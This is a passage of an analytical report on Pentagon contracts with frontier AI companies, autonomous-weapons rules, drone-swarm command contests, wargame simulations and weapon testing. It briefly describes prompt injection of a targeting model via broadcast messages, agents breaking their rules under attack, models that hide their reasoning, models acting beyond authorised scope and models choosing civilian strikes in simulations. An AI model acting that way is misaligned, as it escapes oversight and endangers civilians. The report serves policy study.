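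Whether the contract freezes the 2023 directive may already matter if the Pentagon has made the update Trump ordered without publishing it. But the guarantee would be limited, because a frozen directive would preserve its testing rules, and perhaps the senior review, without requiring a person to approve each attack.

### The cloud, the safety stack and the engineers

OpenAI relies at least as heavily on safeguards outside the clause. The first is that the agreement covers use of the model through the cloud (on remote servers), but not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. This would stop the Pentagon from putting the model aboard a drone that keeps choosing targets after an enemy jams its radio.

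OpenAI goes too far in concluding that the contract cannot lead to fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need the model on board. As The Decoder points out, a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a server, with no person involved. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator has to intervene, not on where the software runs. Engineers may have good reasons to avoid this design, since a drone that needs a constant connection is easier to disrupt, but restricting the model to the cloud does not prohibit it.

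The second safeguard is the "safety stack", the layers of software and training that make a model refuse some requests. It includes classifiers, programs that monitor how people use the model. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack and can use it to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no comparable way to check its own limits. A classifier could probably catch an openly worded request to run an armed drone. It would be less reliable on a request to rank the vehicles in a video, because the same answer might go to an analyst or directly to a munition.

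The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI may decide what the system will do. Tillipman says that what happens if the stack blocks a lawful use depends on unpublished language. In an academic paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control of the technology may limit the Pentagon more than the express restrictions Anthropic wanted. That would be an odd result, since the Pentagon had complained about a supplier having a veto.

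OpenAI's discretion has looked less secure since Trump signed NSPM-11 and the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. If OpenAI's software blocked authorised military work, the Pentagon could accuse the company of "manipulating" its model too.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document predating the February agreement called for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon released the document in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not final. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Given these denials, the phrase is probably not in force. But the corresponding passage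 in the February agreement is blacked out, and as of the September report neither side had produced the correct version of the earlier document.

As a third safeguard, OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop", which here means taking part in the deployment rather than approving attacks. The February amendment does provide for engineers, who may work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They help government staff install and use the system. They might notice misuse and report it to the company, but nothing public gives them the power to stop it. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might give them that power, but the government redacted all of it.

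### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argues that these layers should be judged together. It says other companies had weakened their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas its own limits do not depend on the customer's good faith. When asked whether the deal would let the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons, the company said it was "confident that this cannot happen". This is a fair answer to critics who read only the clause, because a company that controls the servers and the software can refuse uses that its contract permits.

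OpenAI describes the contract as stricter than the published text. A July statement by the company listed "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its contractual restrictions, with no exception for cases where policy allows it. A spokesman told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflected the same ban. By late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was reporting as fact that OpenAI bars this use. Either the contract has a stricter term that OpenAI left unpublished, and it would be strange to publish only the weaker one, or the company is presenting its own red line as a contract term.

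Elsewhere OpenAI's wording is closer to the Pentagon's. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the deal required "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). That requirement doesn't by itself rule out a munition that finds its own targets, because a commander can still be responsible for it. The principles that OpenAI published in July rule out decisions over the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", but "appropriate", which the directive also uses, is open to interpretation.

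### What is public about the other suppliers

Even less is known about the terms OpenAI's competitors agreed to. xAI reportedly agreed on 23 February to let the military use its model Grok on classified systems for all lawful uses. By 1 May the Pentagon had also signed agreements for classified work with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

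The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four companies had agreed in July 2025 to refine their models for problems in areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits OpenAI and Anthropic later announced. The agreements are some evidence of how closely the companies work with the military, but an autonomous system can be an unarmed supply truck, so a company could agree to this work and still refuse to arm a drone.

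None of the released documents on Google or xAI has an oversight section like OpenAI's. But OpenAI's section appeared in the agreement stage covering classified networks, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's agreements from that stage. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either company negotiated a weapons clause, or how it would compare with OpenAI's.

The type of agreement makes this harder to find out. The 2025 awards are "other transactions", which fall outside the ordinary procurement regulations, and their terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. Poulson, who reports on military AI contracts, notes that these awards are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website.

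### Who could enforce the clause

A contract can restrain the military more tightly than the law does. Tillipman points out that suppliers routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that an agency buying ordinary commercial software starts from the seller's standard terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon could have agreed that no OpenAI model would direct a weapon unless an operator had approved the target. That term would have been much stricter than the directive and would not have needed a vote in Congress.

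But only the Pentagon and OpenAI could ordinarily enforce such a term, so a family whose house was hit by mistake could not normally sue for breach of it. The two parties can also agree to drop the term. They wrote the surveillance amendment within three days of signing the contract, and they could loosen the weapons clause just as fast without telling anyone.

OpenAI would first have to discover the breach. Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed schoolchildren in Iran. OpenAI may be better able to detect misuse if its classifiers and engineers have access to the information they need, but much of the relevant activity is secret, and a model's output can pass through several other programs before anyone fires.

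OpenAI mentions terminating the contract as its remedy for a breach. Tillipman cautions that its right to do so depends on undisclosed terms about notice, time to fix the breach and dispute resolution. Under an ordinary government contract, a supplier generally cannot terminate because the government broke a term, though an "other transaction" can give it a broader right to do so. Suing for damages would also be difficult, because OpenAI would have to prove a financial loss from the misuse, and it might have none if the Pentagon had paid every bill on time.

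OpenAI would also give up the Pentagon's business, and it has seen what happened to Anthropic. If it withdrew anyway, the Pentagon would lose OpenAI's model but could turn to one of its other suppliers.

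## Frontier models that recommend targets or direct drones

Anthropic and OpenAI both negotiated over autonomous weapons, but their models' known military uses are mostly analysis, planning and cyber operations. Directive 3000.09 covers almost none of these uses, which critics call a gap in the rules. The size of the gap depends on where a weapon system ends and who picks the target, and both are hard to determine when software is between an officer and a group of drones.

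### Where the directive stops

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, even autonomous ones. Suppose the Pentagon sends an AI agent into an enemy's networks with orders to disable air defences. The agent cannot break into one radar site, so it shuts down the power station that supplies the site, and a hospital loses electricity too. The agent chose that target by itself and patients may die, but the directive would not have required three senior officials to approve the agent. The law of war would probably apply, and the Pentagon has separate, largely classified procedures for authorising cyber operations. The exclusion is understandable because most cyber tools never hurt anyone, but it also exempts the dangerous ones from the directive's review.

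Software that recommends targets usually falls under a different exclusion, the one for systems that are not weapon systems. Without some exclusion of this kind, the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to approve programs that schedule fuel deliveries. But the directive treats programs that rank buildings to bomb the same way as those scheduling programs.

The directive covers target ranking by a weapon's own software. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets and point them out to its operator, and the military has to test that function along with the rest of the weapon. If the military moves the function to a server in a headquarters, the testing rules arguably no longer apply. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment needed to use them, so a lawyer could argue that the rules still cover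 the server. Software connected directly to a launcher might fit that definition, but a chatbot that an officer consults before phoning the launcher's crew probably would not.

Decision-support systems still have to follow some rules. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI apply to all the AI it uses, as does the requirement in Trump's June order, NSPM-11, that AI be controllable. Neither requires anyone outside the programme to approve the software before staff use it. The duty to review new weapons for legality does not clearly extend to software that only gives advice. Biden's framework came closest to filling the gap, with its rule on AI estimates of civilian casualties, but Trump cancelled the framework.

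### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). The military reportedly got access to Claude through Palantir, a data company whose software the Pentagon uses widely.

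Nobody has said publicly what Claude did in the Venezuela raid. A Guardian article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* said Claude's role was unclear and noted that the model can do anything from processing documents to piloting drones. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, but no public information links Claude to the choice of any target. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* that the company could not comment on whether any operation had used its model.

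According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive alarmed the Pentagon by asking Palantir about the raid. Emil Michael's court declaration about a similar conversation does not describe Claude's task either.

The evidence on Iran is weaker. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the early 2026 campaign against Iran. Ayeza Areej, a researcher at an Islamabad think tank, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that AI-assisted systems helped the military reach this pace, but she names no system and cites no source. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military used Claude during the conflict, also without citing a source.

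A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not show that people had no time to think about each target. Planners can choose airfields and bunkers weeks before a war, and many teams work at once. Twenty teams sharing the work would have had nearly half an hour for each target. The rate would be much more worrying if most of the targets were vehicles that the military found on the day, but Central Command's claim does not show whether they were.

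Contracts are firmer evidence of what the Pentagon wants from language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American programmes, among them Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team that included Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. Thunderforge is supposed to draft operations plans and orders, propose courses of action and test them in automated wargames. Its first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Drinkall distinguishes software like this, which affects what commanders decide, from software that only helps them see the battlefield.

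In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no autonomous weapon that contained a frontier model. None appears to have become public by early December, though secret programmes could exist. A Ukrainian drone developer claimed in June that ten drones, cut off from their operators, had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. Areej, who recounts the claim, does not identify the AI as a frontier model, and a small drone would more likely carry a narrow image-recognition program.

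The drones that the Pentagon is buying in bulk are less autonomous. It has ordered 14,000 from the Californian start-up Neros, whose winning design can fly itself "to an operator-selected target", according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). If the drone can attack only targets that an operator has selected, the directive would class it as semi-autonomous.

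### A contest to command drones in plain English

On 13 January 2026, ten days after the raid in Venezuela, the Pentagon opened a contest that brings language models much closer to weapons. The Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for a group of uncrewed vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted troops to give orders in plain language rather than by "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also wanted the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", to always understand what the system was doing and why.

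Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the guidance to entrants. One tells the vehicles to hold their position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't specify what counts as a threat or what to do when one crosses the line. The software has to work out both, though it could get the first answer from another program.

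The guidance warns that jamming or terrain may cut the orchestrator off from its operator, and that the orchestrator may eventually have to run without the cloud. It therefore requires an honest display of communications and autonomous behaviour, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This is sensible, since on Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot officer had such a false assumption about what his launchers would do. But running without the cloud would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to keep its models off devices like drones. Open models would fit better, because the Pentagon can modify them and could in principle run them on its own hardware. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's May agreement with the Pentagon centres on a family of such models, designed to support agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

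The contest has five phases, and the later ones include finding targets and eventually attacking them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they wanted generative AI to translate commands and not to control how the drones behave. Most of what is public about the entrants also comes from people whom Bloomberg did not name:

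| Company | Reported part in the contest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Translating voice commands for two defence companies' entries, with no part in operating the swarm or targeting | Two unnamed people |
| SpaceX and xAI | Working together on the whole project | Press reports |
| Anthropic | Translating a commander's intent and coordinating the drones, with no autonomous targeting; the bid did not win | One unnamed person for the content of the bid |
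| Google | Withdrew on 11 February, after its entry had succeeded and after an internal ethics review | Unnamed people, and records that Bloomberg saw |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) describes OpenAI's role, and its *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports Google's withdrawal. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* describes Anthropic's bid, and The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that it failed. The bid would have allowed a person to watch the drones and stop them. Anthropic also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on safely developing and evaluating autonomous weapons. If the account is accurate, Anthropic was willing to help command drones that might kill people while refusing to let Claude run fully autonomous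 weapons. Amodei made about the same distinction in his public statement.

The contest was meant to last six months. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the Pentagon said in November it would publish the results once the contest ended, so the public does not yet know which companies' models, if any, will direct armed drones.

In a related experiment on 8 January, the military flew one lead drone and three attack drones against three simulated tanks, but accounts differ on what the software did. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, the swarm behaved as a semi-autonomous weapon, though the narrator's account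 suggests it may have been an autonomous one.

### One strike in three set-ups

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher fires on American troops, drives into a freight yard and parks under a tarpaulin among 60 ordinary trucks. An American officer has a surveillance drone overhead and four attack drones ready. She can use a frontier model in several ways.

The model processes the video, some intercepted calls and a patrol's report, then ranks the five trucks most likely to be the launcher, with pictures. The officer approves the first one, and an attack drone flies itself there. Because a person selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode. The directive's rules on testing apply to the drone but probably not to the model that produced the list.

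It is unclear what "selected" means. The officer might study the pictures for ten minutes or approve the top entry on every list within two seconds, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not distinguish between the two. The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" might, but the directive applies it to weapon systems, while the weakness here is in the model's recommendations.

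Suppose an officer attacking a freight yard tells a model, "Destroy that launcher and its resupply trucks, and stay away from the fuel depot," and the model assigns drones to the targets. If she has already marked four vehicles on her screen, she has selected the targets, and the model only decides which drone goes to each. If the model instead determines which trucks carry rockets, no person has selected them, and the model and the drones together would seem to form an autonomous weapon. That weapon would need both rounds of senior review, because attacking a freight yard is not the kind of defence that the exemptions cover.

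A single setting can move the system from one class to another. The officer selects the targets if she must approve the model's choices before the system acts, but if the system proceeds unless she objects, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Software designers routinely change settings like this, and the directive does not name an official responsible for noticing when they do.

The Pentagon could also argue that the directive doesn't cover the orchestrator because it is unarmed software. The argument is weak when the software sends targets straight to armed drones, because the directive would then cover the drones but not the software that chooses their targets. But nothing in the directive expressly rules it out. If the Pentagon accepts that the directive applies, officials still have to decide what they are approving. The orchestrator is supposed to work with any vehicle,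 including ones that were never built to cooperate. Approval of the software with four small drones may not cover the same software with an armed boat, and the rule on modified weapons gives little help with parts that can be combined in so many ways.

In a **free hunt**, the officer orders the model to find and destroy every launcher in the district over the next six hours. The model directs the cameras, picks the targets and attacks them without asking her. This is the easiest of the three set-ups to classify. It is an autonomous weapon system wherever the model runs, and it needs realistic tests, legal reviews and both rounds of senior review.

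| | Ranked list | Translated order | Free hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the targets | The officer, from the model's list | The officer or the model, depending on how specific the order is | The model |
| Class under the directive | The drone is semi-autonomous; the model is probably outside the directive | Semi-autonomous if she named the targets, otherwise autonomous | Autonomous |
| Senior review | No | Only if the model selects | Yes, unless the Pentagon waives it |
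| Does the law of war apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main uncertainty | How much attention an approval requires | Whether an order identifies targets, and what the weapon system includes | Whether the model could pass the tests |

The directive is strictest about letting a model freely search for and attack targets, which no frontier model is publicly known to have done, but weakest on models that produce ranked lists of targets. Ranking targets most resembles the planning and analysis that the Pentagon already uses frontier models for.

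The translated order also casts doubt on the idea that generative AI is safe as long as it only translates. A model can handle "Destroy the launcher in bay 14" with little more than translation, but for "Destroy its resupply trucks," somebody has to decide which trucks those are. A company that wants to keep its model out of targeting would have to make the model stop and ask whenever an order doesn't identify the targets, but the Pentagon is running the contest partly because it doesn't want operators to direct every step.

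### Whether the officer's approval comes too late

The directive focuses mostly on the last steps before an attack. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks the judgments that matter may already have been made by then. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents built on language models. ("Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.) These agents combine a model with tools and a memory. An agent divides a goal into steps, uses a tool such as a camera or a database, checks the result, and repeats this until it determines that the goal has been met.

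Davidovic picks out four features that make these agents useful to a commander, and argues that each takes some judgment away from her:

- **Initiative.** The agent can send another sensor to look at a doubtful truck without going back to a person. It also decides when to consult a person. If programmers write a rule for that, the model still has to interpret the rule.
- **Interpretation.** It reconciles a video showing four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and may treat the mismatch itself as significant. People may find it hard to reconstruct why.
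- **Goals.** Told to keep control of the air over a sector, it sets its own sub-goals and reorders them when something changes. The commander's intention may not survive this intact.
- **Memory.** It may rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. An observer who doesn't know about the ambush cannot easily tell whether the agent knows more than she does or has made a mistake.

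In the freight yard, the agent would have discarded 56 of the 61 vehicles before the officer saw the list. It would also have decided which reports to treat as reliable and when to stop searching.

Davidovic proposes a minimum test for human judgment, which is that it must help explain why the strike happened as it did, not merely be a necessary step. She compares the officer to a prosecutor whose police colleague reports that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge in good faith, but the colleague's omission is the main explanation for why an innocent man was charged.

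Davidovic's complaint is about filtering that no person has done. An obvious objection is that commanders have always depended on summaries, since no general watches all the video and intelligence officers leave things out too. But those officers are people, so human judgment still explains the outcome, and a general can ask them what they discarded and why. This answers the objection well on responsibility but less well on accuracy, because a tired analyst may well miss more than the agent does.

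She goes too far, though, in treating the final approval as little more than "window-dressing". An officer who looks at the first picture and sees a school bus can still prevent the strike. But if the patrol noted that drivers sleep in their cabs and the agent left this out as irrelevant, the officer could not learn it from the screen. Approval is therefore a decent check on visibly wrong entries but almost no check on missing facts, and proportionality often depends on facts of that kind.

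The argument is also largely about the future. Davidovic reports no experiment and accepts that armed forces' progress with such agents is unclear. Her main example, Anduril's Lattice, combines data from many sensors into one picture, but she finds no public evidence that a language model runs it. She does have good evidence of intent, since Hegseth's January strategy called for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

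Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. Instead, she wants governments to stop relying on human judgment as the main safeguard where it cannot work. She also wants them to develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and to build in some controls that no language model interprets. In the freight yard example, one such control could be an ordinary program that shows the officer every report mentioning civilians, regardless of the agent's assessment. This program would be simple to write and would directly address the omission.

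She is less worried about the image-recognition software on attack drones than about the agent in the headquarters, because people can do more to reduce the risk with the drone software. The directive covers the drone software but not the agent.

### Language models in simulated wars

Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested what language models choose when they are allowed to order strikes. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an aerial crisis lasting 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, half of which were strikes. The 15 possible strikes were split evenly among military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

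Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and gave each one a harm score based on the deaths in three real attacks on that kind of target. A strike on a bridge scored 5, and a strike on a residential area scored 221.

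| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The differences in dual-use strikes were too small to mean much. In the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable, but LLaMA was clearly more likely than either of the others to attack a civilian target at least once. The region had little effect on civilian strikes. Across all three models, the average harm score of a dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a short test could make a model look safer than it would be in a long crisis.

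These results are bad, although civilian targets were a small share of the choices. Six countries choosing three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time. Still, the list described the targets plainly, and an officer who ordered a strike on a hospital once in a hundred decisions would lose her job. Strikes on dual-use targets are not violations in themselves, because such targets can be lawful.

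Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to choose them, that the harm scores rest on very few cases, and that he has no human players to compare the models with. He tested public models, not versions adapted for military use, and their makers have since replaced all three. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the Pentagon's current models would do. Its most useful finding is probably that models can behave quite differently in the same situation, so choosing a supplier is partly a choice about risk to civilians.

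Drinkall wants to inform the use of models as advisers, but his simulations are closer to the free hunt because nobody reviewed the models' choices. An officer with a ranked list would presumably reject an entry marked "refugee camp". She would find it much harder to spot a camp that the model had mislabelled as a vehicle depot. The simulations don't test for that error, because every target came with a correct label.

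### The law still covers the person who approves

Defenders of the existing rules reply that the law of war applies to the officer whatever software advised her, and that she cannot excuse herself by pointing to the model's list of targets. If she knows that the model is often wrong and approves its first choice without checking it, she has failed in her own duty. They therefore see no gap in the rules and no need to decide whether the model is part of a weapon system.

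The reply is right about coverage, and it avoids the directive's odd result that moving a function from a drone to a server changes which rules apply. It also reaches beyond the officer, because the duty to take precautions also falls on those who plan attacks. A commander's decision to tell her staff to use an untested model for targeting can therefore be judged under the law.

But the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. Suppose the agent leaves out the report about the sleeping drivers, the officer checks the pictures carefully, and ten drivers die. The officer has probably done nothing unlawful. The programmers did not know about the freight yard, and the agent has no legal duties, so it is possible that no one broke the law. Davidovic's argument is strongest in this case, because the officer's lawful judgment explains very little about why the drivers died.

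A human analyst can make the same omission, so the law has never guaranteed a good outcome. But armies know a good deal about training analysts and much less about when a frontier model will omit an important fact. An officer may reasonably rely on a tool that her department has tested for this purpose and given her, but whether her reliance is reasonable depends heavily on the quality of the tests. For software outside the directive, the Pentagon's duty to run these tests comes mainly from its general AI principles.

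## Whether frontier models can pass the required tests: the 2026 audit of Pentagon AI projects

The directive's testing requirements for software that counts as part of a weapon are far more specific than the Pentagon's general AI principles. They apply even to weapons exempt from senior review. When Anthropic says frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, it is in effect predicting that the models would fail these tests.

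No frontier model is publicly known to have taken the required tests as part of a weapon. It is still possible to examine what the tests require and whether the Pentagon has the staff to run them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published evidence on staffing in October 2026.

### What testers would have to show

In the free hunt described in the last section, a model searches a district for rocket launchers and attacks them without human approval. The Department of Defense directive requires such a weapon to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes falling for decoys and false signals, so a munition that destroys a plywood launcher has failed even if nothing in it malfunctioned.

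Narrow software can do badly here too. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a Pentagon research project whose engineers trained a robot to detect people by letting it watch Marines walk about for several days. The robot then failed to detect any of the Marines who tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

But the robot only looked at pictures, whereas a frontier model also reads text and cannot reliably separate information from instructions. An enemy who knows that the model reads intercepted radio traffic could broadcast a message telling it that the launcher has moved to another street. Engineers call this prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million such attacks on 22 AI agents and got them to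 break their rules more than 60,000 times, a success rate of about 3 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying, and most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Testers can hire a team to attack the model in the same way, with full knowledge of how it works. They can also insist that engineers cut off any source of text the model doesn't need.

The directive also requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the weapon does that nobody designed. A classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) has a short list of possible outputs, even if nobody can list all the images that might produce them. But an agent chooses a series of steps, and if it has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible series. No test programme could cover a noticeable share of them.

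The directive defines an "operating state" as a variable that reflects the system's status, and a "state transition matrix" as a description of how the system moves from one state to another. After a software change, the Pentagon's operational test office can order new tests of each new or revised state. These definitions and tests work well for older machines, such as a ship's gun that is off, tracking or firing. A frontier model has no comparable list of states, because its next action can depend on everything it has read so far.

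Engineers can recover some of this order by putting an ordinary program around the model. The program might have four states (searching, waiting, asking and attacking) and a rule against attacking outside a mapped boundary. Testers can check such a program almost completely, which would establish that the system can't attack a truck outside the boundary, though not that the model will pick the right truck inside it. Testers also need long trials, since the models in Drinkall's simulated wars chose more harmful strikes in the later turns. In 2026 several laboratories reported that their models had acted outside their authorised scope, so this part of the directive deserves particular attention.

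Another rule requires technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Auditing is easier than explaining, because engineers can record everything the model reads and does. Any deep learning system is opaque, but a frontier model will also offer plausible explanations that may be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints when they used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

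Newer models may explain their choices more accurately, but testers would have to establish that. They can check an explanation better by changing one fact at a time. If the model's explanation for choosing a truck cites its tarpaulin, testers can remove the tarpaulin and see whether the model still chooses that truck. They are much less able to check data sources, because the makers of frontier models keep much of their training data secret and the Pentagon would have to negotiate access.

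The AI in a weapon also needs well-defined uses. Testers can check whether it can "find launchers of this model in open desert by day", but "help the commander" is too vague to test. A programme can narrow the use until testing is manageable, but this weakens the case for choosing a frontier model over a small classifier that is cheaper, fits on the drone and is easier to test. This trade-off may do more than any official's refusal to keep frontier models out of munitions.

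After the initial operational tests, further changes must be tested to show that they have not weakened the weapon's critical safety features. Engineers can test a retrained classifier on the old images and compare the scores, but a new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in every task and get worse at something nobody thought to retest. The directive favours automated testing, which would let a programme rerun thousands of old cases whenever the supplier delivers a new version.

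The Pentagon could also keep using the version it tested. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, so that version would not change. But keeping an old version is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's wish to use new models within 30 days of their release. It also does not satisfy the requirement that testers confirm a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", unless the Pentagon can retrain the model without waiting for the supplier.

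### About 3,000 trials without a failure

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. For example, testers might want to be 95 per cent confident that the munition will attack the wrong target no more than once in 1,000 attacks.

If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 0.999. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers need enough trials that a weapon this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record through luck:

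0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. (Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation of 3,000.) If they allowed for one failure, they would need about 4,700 trials, and for two, about 6,300.

The test can also reject good weapons. A munition that fails once in 10,000 attacks, a tenth of the failure rate the standard allows, has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

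A test range that runs 20 trials a day would need five months to complete 3,000. A computer simulation might process 3,000 recordings in an afternoon, but the trials have to be independent, and 3,000 frames of the same truck on the same road are closer to one trial.

The trials also have to match the conditions in which the weapon will be used. The munition described earlier, which recognises launchers in the desert but confuses them with fuel tankers in towns, could pass all 2,995 trials in the desert. If one in ten of its attacks then took place in a town, and it hit a tanker in one of every 20 of those, its overall failure rate would be 1 in 200, five times the limit. More desert trials would not have revealed the problem. To show a rate of 1 in 1,000 separately in five settings, each with and without jamming, testers would need about 30,000 trials.

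Engineers testing a classifier have a fair idea of which conditions matter, such as light, distance and camouflage. A frontier model's answer may also depend on how an officer words an order or which report it is given first, so there are many more conditions to test.

An agent makes many decisions, so small error rates add up. If it makes 200 independent decisions during a six-hour hunt, with a one in 1,000 chance of getting each wrong, it has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. Some mistakes, such as using the wrong camera, may do no harm, but attacking the wrong truck could kill its driver.

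### Capable models and reliable ones

Most published tests of frontier models measure how often they succeed, not how predictable they are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of tasks to see whether a model gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes, fails predictably and avoids severe errors. It found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

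These were civilian tasks, and newer models are more capable and may well be more reliable. But reliability has improved more slowly than capability, and a weapon needs reliability. An assistant that solves a hard problem nine times out of ten is very useful to a programmer because the programmer can discard the failed answer, which isn't possible with a munition.

This evidence supports Anthropic's caution about free hunts. It is a much weaker argument against using a model only to translate an officer's order after she has marked the targets. Fewer errors are possible in that case, testers can state the correct answer in advance, and an ordinary program can reject any command aimed at a vehicle she didn't mark.

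### What GAO asked

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the GAO review in its report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its guidance on "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. The guidance includes the five ethical principles that the directive imposes on weapons and six "tenets" from a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as oversight, requirements and staff.

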